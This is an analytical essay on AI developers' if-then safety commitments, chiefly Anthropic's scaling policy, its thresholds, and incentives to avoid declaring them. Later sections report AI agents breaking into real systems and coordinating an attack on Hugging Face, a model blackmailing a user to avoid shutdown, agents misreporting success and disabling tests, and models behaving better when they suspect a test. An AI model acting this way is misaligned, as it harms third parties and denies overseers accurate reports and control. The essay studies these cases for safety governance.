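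This is partly true of Mythos Preview. Anthropic found it hard to say whether the model had crossed the threshold for basic chemical and biological weapons, but applied safeguards it considered at least as strong as its ASL-3 protections. These included security against theft of the weights. But Anthropic designed the ASL-3 security standard to stop attackers without state backing, and a model that excels at hacking is especially attractive to foreign intelligence services. Karnofsky warned in 2024 that stealing one generation of weights might make the next easier to steal.

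The filters were less useful. The classifiers that Anthropic applied under its policy screened for requests related to chemical and biological weapons, so they would not have stopped someone from asking how to break into a web browser. Hacking requests are also harder to filter, because a company testing its own software and a criminal attacking it may ask for exactly the same thing.

Anthropic later built separate protections for cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) reports that by October, safeguards on its generally available models blocked most cybersecurity work, while vetted professionals could apply for one of three levels of greater access. The company had already exempted trusted users from its biological filters in a similar way, so it could draw on some of that experience, though it could not reuse the filters.

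Broad safeguards are therefore a good reason to invest in security early, but the choice of triggers still matters. The safeguards also take effect only after a listed trigger has fired, so a specialised model that was very good at hacking but poor at biology might never have received them.

### Triggers for general ability

A developer can respond to general improvements in a model's abilities without knowing what harm they might cause. Karnofsky suggests triggers for planning, coordination and evading oversight, because models with those skills could carry out complex operations whose risks are hard to predict. Anthropic's threshold for automated research has a similar purpose, since much faster AI progress could quickly bring many other dangers.

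Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed that threshold, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. A broader rule applied because the model was "significantly more capable" than those in the last risk report, but that rule only required Anthropic to publish a discussion of how the risks had changed. Early signs of strong general ability also led Anthropic to hold a 24-hour alignment review before using the model widely inside the company.

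A more useful rule would limit access to every significantly more capable model for a few weeks while outside specialists looked for dangers that weren't on the list. The rule would apply to most new generations of models, so the response would have to be practical to repeat. The specialists might still miss something, but they would be examining a real model instead of trying to imagine one.

### Incident reports and scheduled reviews

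Incident reports come too late to prevent the first incident, but they can reveal new routes to harm and losses that build up gradually. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Reports from one company can also help others. Anthropic found the break-ins by its own models in a review it began after OpenAI disclosed a similar case. But a bank that loses money to a fraudster will rarely know which model the fraudster used, so small harms are the easiest to overlook.

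Developers can use such reports to update their lists of triggers. In March 2025, Anthropic promised to re-evaluate its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. But the company upgrades its safeguards when a model approaches a danger already on the list, so a sudden improvement in some other ability wouldn't prompt a review.

Reviews on fixed dates would solve that problem, but they wouldn't ensure that the list improves. Anthropic's largest revision took hacking off its watch list just before the subject became urgent. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect three months after the company restricted Mythos Preview, still has no threshold for hacking. That may be deliberate, since the policy covers only very severe harms. Even so, a developer should have to explain publicly why it removes a hazard from its list, and why it hasn't added one that recently led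 it to hold back a model.

### Preparing to absorb harm

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should rely less on prediction and make society more resilient, meaning better able to withstand and recover from harms, whatever they turn out to be. They doubt that anyone can estimate the probability of unprecedented disasters well enough to base policy on it. They also think that policies designed around one predicted danger can worsen others. For example, if governments allowed only a few companies to have powerful models, a failure at one of them could affect everyone.

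Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences outside the model. A request for a persuasive email looks the same to a model whether it comes from a salesperson or a fraudster, but an email provider can check for suspicious links and senders. Software companies can use AI to find flaws before attackers do. Narayanan and Kapoor also want protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. These measures would help against dangers that nobody has predicted, and many would be worthwhile even if AI progress stalled.

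Resilience suits fraud and other gradual harms because early losses give people a warning and a reason to act. In the fraud example, faster adaptation saves about $26 billion. But adaptation can be slow even when everyone knows about the danger. In October 2026, six months after restricting Mythos Preview, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that its partners had found many flaws but that the effort had not yet reduced the risk enough. The company was starting new programmes to help defenders of critical infrastructure and open-source software, who are often short of staff and money.

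The partners' head start also depended on Anthropic keeping the model from attackers. Restricting access supported resilience here by giving defenders time to make repairs. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that other developers soon catch up, but that is more a reason to use the time well than to give it up.

### Harm that cannot be undone

The main argument against relying on resilience is that society can't recover from everything. Suppose, as in the earlier example of a government considering an if-then rule, that a model has a 5 percent chance of causing a $100 billion catastrophe and that safeguards would cost $1 billion. Let f be the share of the damage that people could prevent or repair by responding after the catastrophe began. Waiting then has an expected loss of (1 − f) × $5 billion, ignoring the cost of the response, so it is cheaper than the safeguards only if f is above 80 percent.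 The expected loss is $500 million if f is 90 percent and $2.5 billion if f is 50 percent.

The share of the harm that a later response can prevent or undo, f, may be high for an ordinary fraud. It is much lower for a pandemic, because the disease spreads while people are still working out what has happened, and no later response brings back the dead. For human extinction it is zero. The same reasoning applies to publishing a model's weights, since a developer that discovers a new danger can't recall the copies.

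Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly reply that almost any restriction looks justified if someone can imagine an irreversible disaster it might prevent. Some resilience measures also work before harm occurs. Screening synthetic DNA orders, for instance, could stop an attacker whether or not AI was involved. But such defences have to be in place before a model makes the attack easy, so someone still has to foresee the danger.

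This suggests giving priority to triggers for harms that would be hard to reverse, even if other harms seem more likely. Karnofsky's criteria already favor such triggers, because he asks how much damage would remain after society had responded. An irreversible harm that nobody has imagined is harder to deal with, since it has no trigger and leaves no time to adapt. Releasing models in stages offers some protection, because the developer can still withdraw a model if a few hundred vetted users discover something alarming.

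## Developers' incentives to avoid tripping their own triggers

Under a voluntary policy, the developer that declares a trigger met also pays for the safeguards. A company can therefore have reasons to keep quiet about a test result, even if it foresaw the danger and tested for it accurately.

Suppose the required response costs the developer C. If the developer stays silent about tripping the trigger, outsiders find out with probability q, and exposure then costs it P in fines, lost customers and embarrassment. The developer gains by staying silent when C > qP.

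The table uses invented figures. The penalty is $4 billion, filters and better security cost the developer $1 billion, and a long pause costs it $3 billion.

| Chance of exposure | Expected penalty | If the response is filters and security | If the response is a long pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (the results are unclear) | $0.4 billion | Stays silent | Stays silent |
| 40% (the results are clear, but only staff see them) | $1.6 billion | Declares | Stays silent |
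| 90% (outsiders see all the results) | $3.6 billion | Declares | Declares |

A harsher required response can therefore make developers less likely to admit that they have met a trigger, and may even leave the public less safe. Suppose 100 developers each have a dangerous model, and their chances of being exposed if they stay silent are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent. If the required response is filters and security, the 75 developers with a chance above 25 percent will declare. If it is a long pause, only 25 will. Suppose also that filters and security prevent 60 percent of the harm from a declared model, and a pause prevents 90 percent. Requiring filters and security then prevents 45 percent of the total harm, while requiring a pause prevents about 23 percent.

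The inequality leaves out a developer's own wish to avoid a disaster, which reduces the net burden of the safeguards. It also makes silence look deliberate, when more often what the developer would lose by making a declaration influences how people interpret doubtful evidence.

### Ways to avoid a declaration

A developer can avoid declaring a trigger without lying. It can test half-heartedly, treat an ambiguous result as a pass, or redefine the trigger. Even if the model has clearly met the trigger, the developer can change what the safeguards must achieve. Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the scope of its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, the same month it put the standard into effect. Early tests and definitions do need correcting, so any of these steps may have a good explanation, which makes the self-serving cases hard to identify.

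Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, has written that under the company's old policy he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that its models lacked the relevant capabilities and that its safeguards were on track. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have been extremely damaging, he wrote, because the policy would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down alone, which he thought would have little public benefit. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls.

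His account of the pressure is credible because it is awkward for his employer. GovAI also lists this incentive among Anthropic's reasons for rewriting the policy. His view that the judgments were reasonable is weaker evidence, since people under pressure often don't notice how it affects them.

### Anthropic's research-acceleration threshold

The best-documented case is Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, because an outside evaluator could compare what the company wrote privately with what it published. The threshold's definition has changed several times.

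| Policy in force from | What would meet the threshold |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | AI automates an entry-level researcher's work, or dramatically accelerates scaling |
| March 2025 | The same two conditions, now separate levels with their own safeguards |
| February 2026 | AI compresses two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| April 2026 | The same, with "progress" clarified to mean overall capabilities |
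| July 2026 | Anthropic observes or expects a doubling of progress, plausibly because of AI, or its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers |

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower of the two levels then in force, the automation of entry-level research. But Anthropic wrote that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that level, along with the duty to make an affirmative case once a model reached it.

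Karnofsky had been pushing for the rewrite for a year, although the timing looks convenient. Anthropic had also already found a way to rely less on the doubtful judgement. When it launched the previous model, it promised a report on sabotage risks for every clearly more capable model, whether or not that model reached the level. It published the report on Opus 4.6 the day it announced its determination.

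The remaining threshold was much higher. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a forum post about the October 2024 policy, quotes Anthropic's estimate that effective compute had been growing about 35-fold a year. Making two years of progress at that rate in a single year would multiply effective compute more than 1,000-fold.

In April, after readers pointed out an ambiguity, Anthropic clarified that it meant a doubling of progress in AI capabilities, not of researchers' productivity. It said the change did not significantly alter the policy's substance. This seems fair, since "two years of AI progress" more naturally describes results than effort. But the two readings lead to very different conclusions, because even a quarter of the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally reported in the autumn would have met a threshold based on productivity.

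The first outside criticism came in May, in METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but did not think Anthropic's February report adequately supported that conclusion. METR also reviewed changes it expected Anthropic to make to the report.

Under the July version, which was still in force in November, progress counts as doubled only if it is twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest rate the company had sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. AI must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress. In the policy's example, normal progress multiplies effective compute by 9 in a year, so doubled progress would multiply it by 81.

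### The August report and the November declaration

On 14 August, Anthropic published a risk report covering its models up to 15 July. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) noted that, according to Anthropic, Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code the company merged into its products. In the public version, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "low". A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), observed that the company was less confident in this rating than before because the models had reached the top of its best task-based tests.

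On the threshold itself, the public version of the report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). It left out the private version's central estimate, which was just below two and which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. It also left out the private version's statement that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

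METR published its review of the section on 5 November, along with its finding that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". In the policy's example, an acceleration of 1.97 corresponds to about 76-fold growth and an acceleration of two to 81-fold, a difference far smaller than the error in any such measurement. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the "early warning threshold", though most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that they had not.

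Anthropic was preparing to go public and had to describe its risks to investors. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared successive versions of one paragraph in the prospectus. On 26 October, the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it admitted that this had already happened and wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 6 November, Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted assessment, wrote in a personal capacity that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already.

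In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic said it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that the model did not seem close to replacing the company's whole research staff. The next day, Anthropic filed a new version of the prospectus, now saying it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold", based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". It also deleted a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

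The two documents are compatible because the system card assesses one model and the prospectus assesses the company's rate of progress. The policy also explicitly allows a determination based on expectation, which is sensible because by the time benchmark scores reveal faster progress, the research behind them is already finished. But the prospectus doesn't say which future models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

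### What the declaration required

The declaration did not require Anthropic to stop anything. The policy lists measures that the company will take at this threshold regardless of what its competitors do, including ambitious security research projects, systematic assessments of its models' alignment, and the central records of AI development already on its roadmap. Anthropic must also publish its progress on them, subject to review by at least one outside expert. It had launched the security projects by April, seven months before the declaration.

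The policy also recommends much stricter measures for the whole industry. A developer at this threshold should make a strong argument that its models won't significantly help even state-backed users to cause a catastrophe, whether through its products or by stealing the weights. That argument should also cover malicious insiders, including the chief executive. The developer should also show that the models have no dangerous goals or are otherwise unlikely to cause catastrophic harm on their own. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally.

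In the prospectus, Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold and would publish further reports. Twenty days later, Amodei announced a pretraining delay that went beyond what the policy required.

This sequence fits the incentive model well. Under the old policy, the higher of the two research levels was generally understood to require protection against state-backed thieves, which Karnofsky thought might take a pause of years to achieve. Anthropic never declared that a model had reached that level. Once the required response was mostly work already under way, the company declared the threshold met based on a forecast. But its models were also improving rapidly, so an honest company could have made the same declarations in the same order.

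### Motivated judgement or honest uncertainty

The strongest evidence of motivated judgement is the difference between the two versions of the August report. Anthropic knew that a doubling was plausible but told the public only that it hadn't happened. The omission made the company look further from its threshold than it privately thought it might be. Commercial secrecy doesn't explain the omission well, because admitting the uncertainty would have revealed no research methods.

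Other evidence suggests that Anthropic was honestly uncertain. Its private estimate was below two, and most of METR's researchers also leaned towards a figure below two after seeing the company's data. METR's later benchmark estimates included figures above and below two. Anthropic also gave METR the private version that exposed the discrepancy. In the same report, it raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" and disclosed that a gap in its classifiers had gone unnoticed for eleven months.

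The evidence therefore supports Anthropic's judgement about the threshold more than the way the company reported it. Karnofsky hoped that risk reports would be more honest once their conclusions no longer triggered severe consequences. This case is some evidence against that, because the consequences were mild by August and the public version still left out the inconvenient half of the estimate.

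The incentives at this threshold also became less one-sided as the share sale approached. Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, describes the company's core business plan as using AI to improve AI, and reports that Anthropic tells investors it will lose to its rivals otherwise. To an investor who believes this, a declaration of accelerating research could be good news. The cost of declaring, C, might even have been negative, so the November declaration is weak evidence of whether Anthropic would declare a biological trigger that could drive away customers.

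Anthropic's forecasts from the summer would help show which of the two readings is right. Expected doublings have counted under the policy since at least July, yet the public statement in the August report was about what had already happened. If the company's researchers were already forecasting a doubling then, it had arguably met the threshold months before it said so. If the forecasts changed only in the autumn, the November date looks honest. METR saw forecasts for a future model but could not publish them because Anthropic redacted them.

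A developer's record of close calls could also reveal bias, because honest errors should fall on both sides of a threshold, while motivated ones should mostly delay declaring that it has been crossed. If an unbiased developer were equally likely to decide each call either way, the chance that ten independent calls would all avoid burdensome obligations would be about 1 in 1,000. Anthropic has made far fewer close calls, and they are not independent. Drafts and internal messages could show more directly whether staff demanded stronger evidence for unwelcome conclusions than for welcome ones. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic's evidence.

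Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees compliance with its policy, responded that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He defended the redactions but acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check.

### Outside determination

The most direct remedy is to have someone other than the developer decide whether a model has met the trigger. An outside evaluator doesn't pay for the safeguards, so their cost no longer influences the decision. But the developer can still influence the decision by controlling the evidence. In the autumn assessment, METR had sole control over its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests for data. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models.

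METR had worked under stricter terms shortly before the November assessment. For Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR worked only from the internal version of the August report, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. That is to the company's credit, but a review that a company can suppress reassures people only if it is published. In the November assessment, METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

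*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR could not do this job even with good access. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. He also considers METR too small, and points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors get their powers from the law.

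METR's criticism of the August report shows that it is willing to embarrass Anthropic, so its ties to the company haven't made it useless as an evaluator. Its lack of authority is the more serious problem. A regulator could appoint the evaluator, guarantee access to the data and require the developer to act on the findings.

Anthropic has a weaker internal version of this. Since April, its Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of a risk report and approve the reviewers. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that the trust had not requested a review of the August report and thought it should request one for at least the next report.

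### Milder consequences and earlier safeguards

Making the response cheaper also encourages honest declarations, but this helps only up to a point. Suppose the only response in the example of 100 developers were a published report that cost $200 million and prevented 10 percent of the harm. Ninety-five developers would declare, but the rule would prevent less than 10 percent of the total harm, compared with 45 percent for filters and security. If the response is too mild, an honest declaration achieves little, and the November declaration came close to this.

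By building the stronger safeguards early, developers can keep them and still reduce the cost of declaring. A developer that has already spent $800 million on filters and security has only $200 million left to lose by declaring, so it would declare even with a 10 percent chance of exposure. Similarly, once Anthropic had promised to write sabotage reports whether or not a model had reached the level, it had less reason to insist that the model was below it. The approach doesn't work for a pause, because a developer can't incur the cost of a pause in advance. Building early also requires spending money on a danger that may never arrive, which is easier to justify for general security than for a narrow safeguard.

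### Penalties for concealment

If a commitment requires an expensive response, the penalty for hiding a result that triggers it must be even larger, because the developer might not be caught. If a pause would cost $3 billion and a hidden result had a 40 percent chance of being exposed, the penalty would have to exceed $7.5 billion to make disclosure the less expensive choice. California's maximum fine is negligible by comparison.

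Raising the chance of exposure may be easier. Anthropic gives its unredacted risk reports to staff with ordinary clearance, so many employees can compare them with the public versions. In February 2026, it expanded its channels for reporting breaches of the policy and let employees ask informally whether something might be a violation. Legal protection would make reporting breaches safer, especially for employees who go to a regulator.

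Securities law has already added some pressure. Anthropic made its declaration in a registration statement, later amended again in *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over material falsehoods and omissions in such a document. The company's statements about acceleration became much franker over fifteen days, but METR published its findings during the same period, so it is unclear how much of the change came from the law. The pressure is also limited because the law protects investors, who may not care about a danger that falls mainly on other people.

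Penalizing every wrong call would give developers a reason to avoid tests whose results they might misjudge. A regulator would do better to punish developers for skipping required tests or withholding results, and to be lenient with those that publish their evidence but misread it. Under such a rule, Anthropic could safely have said in August that it was probably just below the threshold but might be above it. It published only the first of those judgments, and the rule would have required it to explain why it left out the second.

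## Triggering on misalignment instead of capability

Nearly every trigger in use, including Anthropic's research-acceleration threshold, is based on models' capabilities. A misalignment trigger would instead require safeguards, or a halt, when a model tended to behave in seriously misaligned ways. The word "seriously" matters because CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* uses "misaligned" broadly, for anything from misunderstanding a request to lying in pursuit of a deeper goal.

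The distinction between capability and misalignment matters little for misuse, because a terrorist who asks a model for help supplies the intent. When a model acts on its own, the danger depends on its tendencies as well as its capabilities. If a model has n chances to cause some harm, tries in a share a of them and succeeds in a share s of its attempts, it causes the harm about n × a × s times. Capability evaluations measure s, and misalignment tests try to measure a. Given the same number of chances, a model that tries once in 1,000 chances and succeeds once in 100 attempts causes the harm 20 times as often as one that tries once in a million chances and succeeds half the time.

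### The case for each kind of trigger

Capability triggers can give an earlier warning than triggers that require a model to do something terrible, which may come too late. While s is close to zero, a model's tendencies can do little damage, so a developer that monitors s has time to build safeguards before they are needed.

Capability tests also depend less on the model's cooperation than tests of its tendencies do. A model may underperform on purpose, but testers can train it hard on the task, which often brings out an ability it wasn't showing. They can't use training to measure tendencies, because the training would change them.

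The main argument for misalignment triggers is that they track the danger more directly. A reliable model and a treacherous one with the same skills would set off the same capability trigger. Bad behaviour may also persuade people who are unmoved by a test score. Ambiguous biology results did little to convince governments, but the incidents of summer 2026 came shortly before the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed a coordinated slowdown. Worries about faster AI research also contributed, so the endorsements can't be attributed to the incidents alone.

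### What the frameworks require

No leading developer has a trigger based purely on misalignment. The table compares Anthropic's current policy with the nearest equivalents in the 2025 frameworks of Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

| Framework | Condition | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026 | A model has the opportunity and ability to commit high-stakes sabotage | Anthropic describes the model's capabilities and its own monitoring |
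| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | A model understands its situation and can act stealthily enough that it might undermine human control | Automated monitoring of the model's reasoning at first, then measures that researchers have yet to develop |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A model is able and inclined to undermine its safeguards | If the model is also highly capable in a field such as biology, the case for its safeguards must take this into account |

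Anthropic's category covers a model that could use its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions, for instance by altering the results of safety research. The company's February 2026 risk report called this threat "sabotage", and the August report called it "misalignment in high-stakes settings". But the policy lists it among the capability thresholds, so a model can meet it without having misbehaved. If a model meets it, GovAI explains, Anthropic promises only to give details of its models' capabilities and how it monitors them. The stricter demands are only recommendations to the whole industry, as with the research-acceleration threshold.

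OpenAI's condition comes closest to a misalignment trigger because it mentions inclination. However, OpenAI listed the condition among research topics for which it had not set thresholds, so the framework doesn't specify how much inclination is too much.

Anthropic used to require an affirmative case that combined the two approaches. A model's ability to do research triggered the requirement, and the case had to include an argument about the risks from misaligned goals.

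### Conditions that models have already met

The argument for retroactive if-then commitments relies heavily on misalignment, because deception and pretending to be aligned were among the conditions in the imagined promise from 2020. On this view, developers should now pause at least until safety researchers agree on the right safeguards and companies have put them in place.

There is plenty of evidence that models have met such conditions. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe simulations in which leading models covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. In similar experiments a year earlier, some models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down.

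But people in 2020 may have pictured deception in a system that was already powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. Deception appeared earlier, in models with a high *a* and a low *s*, so it is less alarming than they would have expected. The imagined promise also has no workable end point, since researchers may never agree on what is enough. Still, it does expose a real weakness in deciding later, because people get used to behaviour they would once have considered disqualifying.

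### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents (models that carry out long tasks using software tools) on hacking problems. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a shared message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises METR's investigation in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*. Each agent that joined the attack set aside its own task to do so. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, organised themselves into a hierarchy, and got the files they were after. Most agents in OpenAI's tests never found the board.

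Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models entered real external systems during tests, all built by the same outside partner. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the internet. The models were running without their usual safeguards against hacking, as is standard in such tests. In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

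Suppose both companies had been bound by a simple misalignment trigger. If a model broke into a real system without permission, the developer would have to confine it and any closely related models to tightly controlled computers and notify an outside examiner. The developer could not train a more capable model until the examiner accepted its explanation of the cause.

OpenAI would have had to stop in July, and Anthropic in January, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was involved in the first of its four incidents. But Anthropic didn't know about that incident until August. Its first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed the relevant records, and staff found them while gathering transcripts to share with METR. By then, the company had released the model and published a report that rated this kind of risk "very low".

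A misalignment trigger therefore needs to come with a duty to look for misbehaviour. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts, flagged 9.2 million and had Claude review them. It found no other case of similar severity. That is reassuring, but it would be more so if the reviewer had not been related to the models being investigated.

The companies' actions were close to a modest version of the rule. Both paused some training for at least two weeks. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic also attributed its higher risk rating in August to the incidents. It had not yet reviewed the transcripts from the British test. The article also reports that Anthropic's staff were heavily using an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5, which the rule might have forbidden.

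Amodei writes that keeping control of AI depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back when something looks wrong. That summer, holding models back was voluntary, and each company decided for itself what to stop and when to resume.

The developers also decided what the incidents meant. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces a critic's complaint that Anthropic told Congress its incidents were best understood as a result of "the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Anthropic later retreated from this explanation in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which blamed poor operational security but also two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. If the trigger had been the developer's own finding of misalignment, the first explanation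 would have avoided it. A trigger based on an observable act, such as unauthorised entry, would depend less on the developer's interpretation.

### One act or a pattern

A trigger that fired at the first sign of misalignment would fire constantly. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions in which agents wrote software. Agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2 percent of sessions, or roughly 170, and severely evaded monitoring in about as many. Some claimed approval they hadn't received, or disabled tests after reasoning that they shouldn't. A trigger based on such behaviour therefore has to set an acceptable rate.

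Break-ins are much rarer and much worse. Anthropic's first search found three incidents in about 141,000 transcripts, or one in 47,000. The rate among runs that were connected to the internet is probably higher, since the search covered every run that might have been. If the rate were one in 47,000, a test with 1,000 runs would have a 98 percent chance of finding no break-ins. By contrast, 100 runs would have an 87 percent chance of revealing a behaviour that occurs 2 percent of the time. For rare and severe acts, a developer can't wait for a reliable rate, so a single confirmed case should require at least an investigation and tighter access.

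One act may still be a fluke or the product of a badly designed test. Over 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the message board during the Hugging Face attack took part in the attack, which rules out a fluke by one agent. But the agents were influencing one another, so their choices are not 533 independent pieces of evidence.

Repeating the scenario helps more. The UK AI Security Institute replayed its incident and told Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person. The model attacked just as often, which undermines the most charitable explanation, that it would have behaved better if it had known the target was real.

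### Models that suspect a test

One problem with replays and other staged tests is that models increasingly suspect they are being tested. When the UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own audit, which examined the model's internal workings, linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice by the model in 43 percent of transcripts, up from 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic did not report whether those choices made the model look better or worse.

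Whether models behave better or worse when they know they are being tested matters for a trigger, and the evidence is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a test that tempts models to cheat, telling them that it was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 percent to 7 percent, while its predecessor's barely changed. If a commitment had set the limit at 20 percent, the model would have exceeded it without the added line and stayed below it with the line. The result is tentative because it comes from a few days' work and a single test environment.

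OpenAI researchers found the opposite pattern. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling the models only that they were being tested made no significant difference, but telling them the test's correct purpose improved their performance, and telling them a wrong purpose lowered it.

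Test awareness would cause missed detections in some tests and false alarms in others, so a developer can't correct for it by assuming that models always behave better when watched. Records of real use are a better basis for a trigger, but they become available only once the model has access to real systems.

### Repairs that may only hide the problem

A developer can respond to a capability trigger by improving filters and security, without changing the model's abilities. The natural response to misalignment is to repair the model, but no existing method is known to repair it completely. CSIS warns that researchers cannot fully explain misaligned behaviours or confidently prevent them.

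Retraining can also remove the behaviour that a test detects without removing its cause. Suppose that 20 of every 100 models have dangerous aims, and a test catches 16 of them without flagging any safe ones. Of the 84 models that pass, 4 are dangerous, or about 5 percent. The developers then retrain the 16 that failed until they pass too. If retraining removes the dangerous aims from half of them and only teaches the rest to pass, a retrained model has a 50 percent chance of being dangerous, even though it has the same test result as the other models.

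Fable 5.2 may be a mild case of this. It cheated in about 10 percent of runs on peralice's wider benchmark, compared with about 30 percent for Opus 5.5, but the two models seemed to lie, overclaim and exploit weak grading about equally often. The British replays are similarly ambiguous, because newer Claude models attacked less but more often said that they were being tested. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, has a section on "Goodharting", or improving a measure without improving what it is supposed to measure.

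Developers shouldn't use the same test to trigger a pause and to end it. They could keep a second set of tests out of training, ideally held by an outside body, and use each test only a few times. They could also rely on safeguards that work even if the misalignment isn't fixed, such as limiting the model's access and having people approve its riskier actions. These safeguards make the model less useful, but a developer can put them in place within days.

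### METR's review of Anthropic's case

Misalignment triggers can't replace capability triggers, as Anthropic's August 2026 risk report illustrates. Anthropic first argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight intentionally. In several later claims, it infers that the models are safe because nobody has seen them do anything worse. That inference works only if the models couldn't have hidden worse behavior, so the argument about their tendencies depends on a claim about their abilities. The report acknowledges that covert capabilities might be stronger, and test awareness more common, than the company believes.

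METR had already raised the second problem in March. Its main disagreement with Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 was that test awareness might have weakened the company's assessment of the model's alignment (METR, 2026). In October, Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the new argument for METR. According to Mowshowitz's summary, they questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low.

The reviewers called their work "relatively lightweight". Reviewers who see only a company's own report can find weak reasoning but not a break-in the company has overlooked. METR took a broader approach in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of the risks from misaligned agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part.

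A commitment could use both kinds of trigger. Reaching a capability threshold would require the developer to make a case that its model is safe, before anything had gone wrong. A confirmed break-in would suspend that case until an outside examiner accepted a new one. Under such a commitment, the January incident would have cancelled the "very low" rating as soon as Anthropic discovered the incident, and the company would have had to restrict access to the model while it worked out a replacement rating.

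## Whether to require results or specific safeguards

When a model meets a trigger, its developer needs to know which safeguards would be adequate. A commitment can require a result, such as making it unlikely that criminals could steal the model's weights. It can require a specific measure, such as limiting how fast data can leave the computers that store the weights. Or it can specify neither and require the developer to write a safety plan, justify it and follow it.

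Cary Coglianese and David Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) sets out when each approach suits a regulator. Prescribing measures works well when firms are similar enough for one measure to suit them all. Requiring results works well when the regulator can measure them, because each firm can then look for the cheapest way to achieve them. When firms differ and results are hard to measure, Coglianese and Lazer favour requiring each firm to plan, which they call management-based regulation. Food safety rules, for example, make each processing plant work out where contamination could enter its production line and how to control it.

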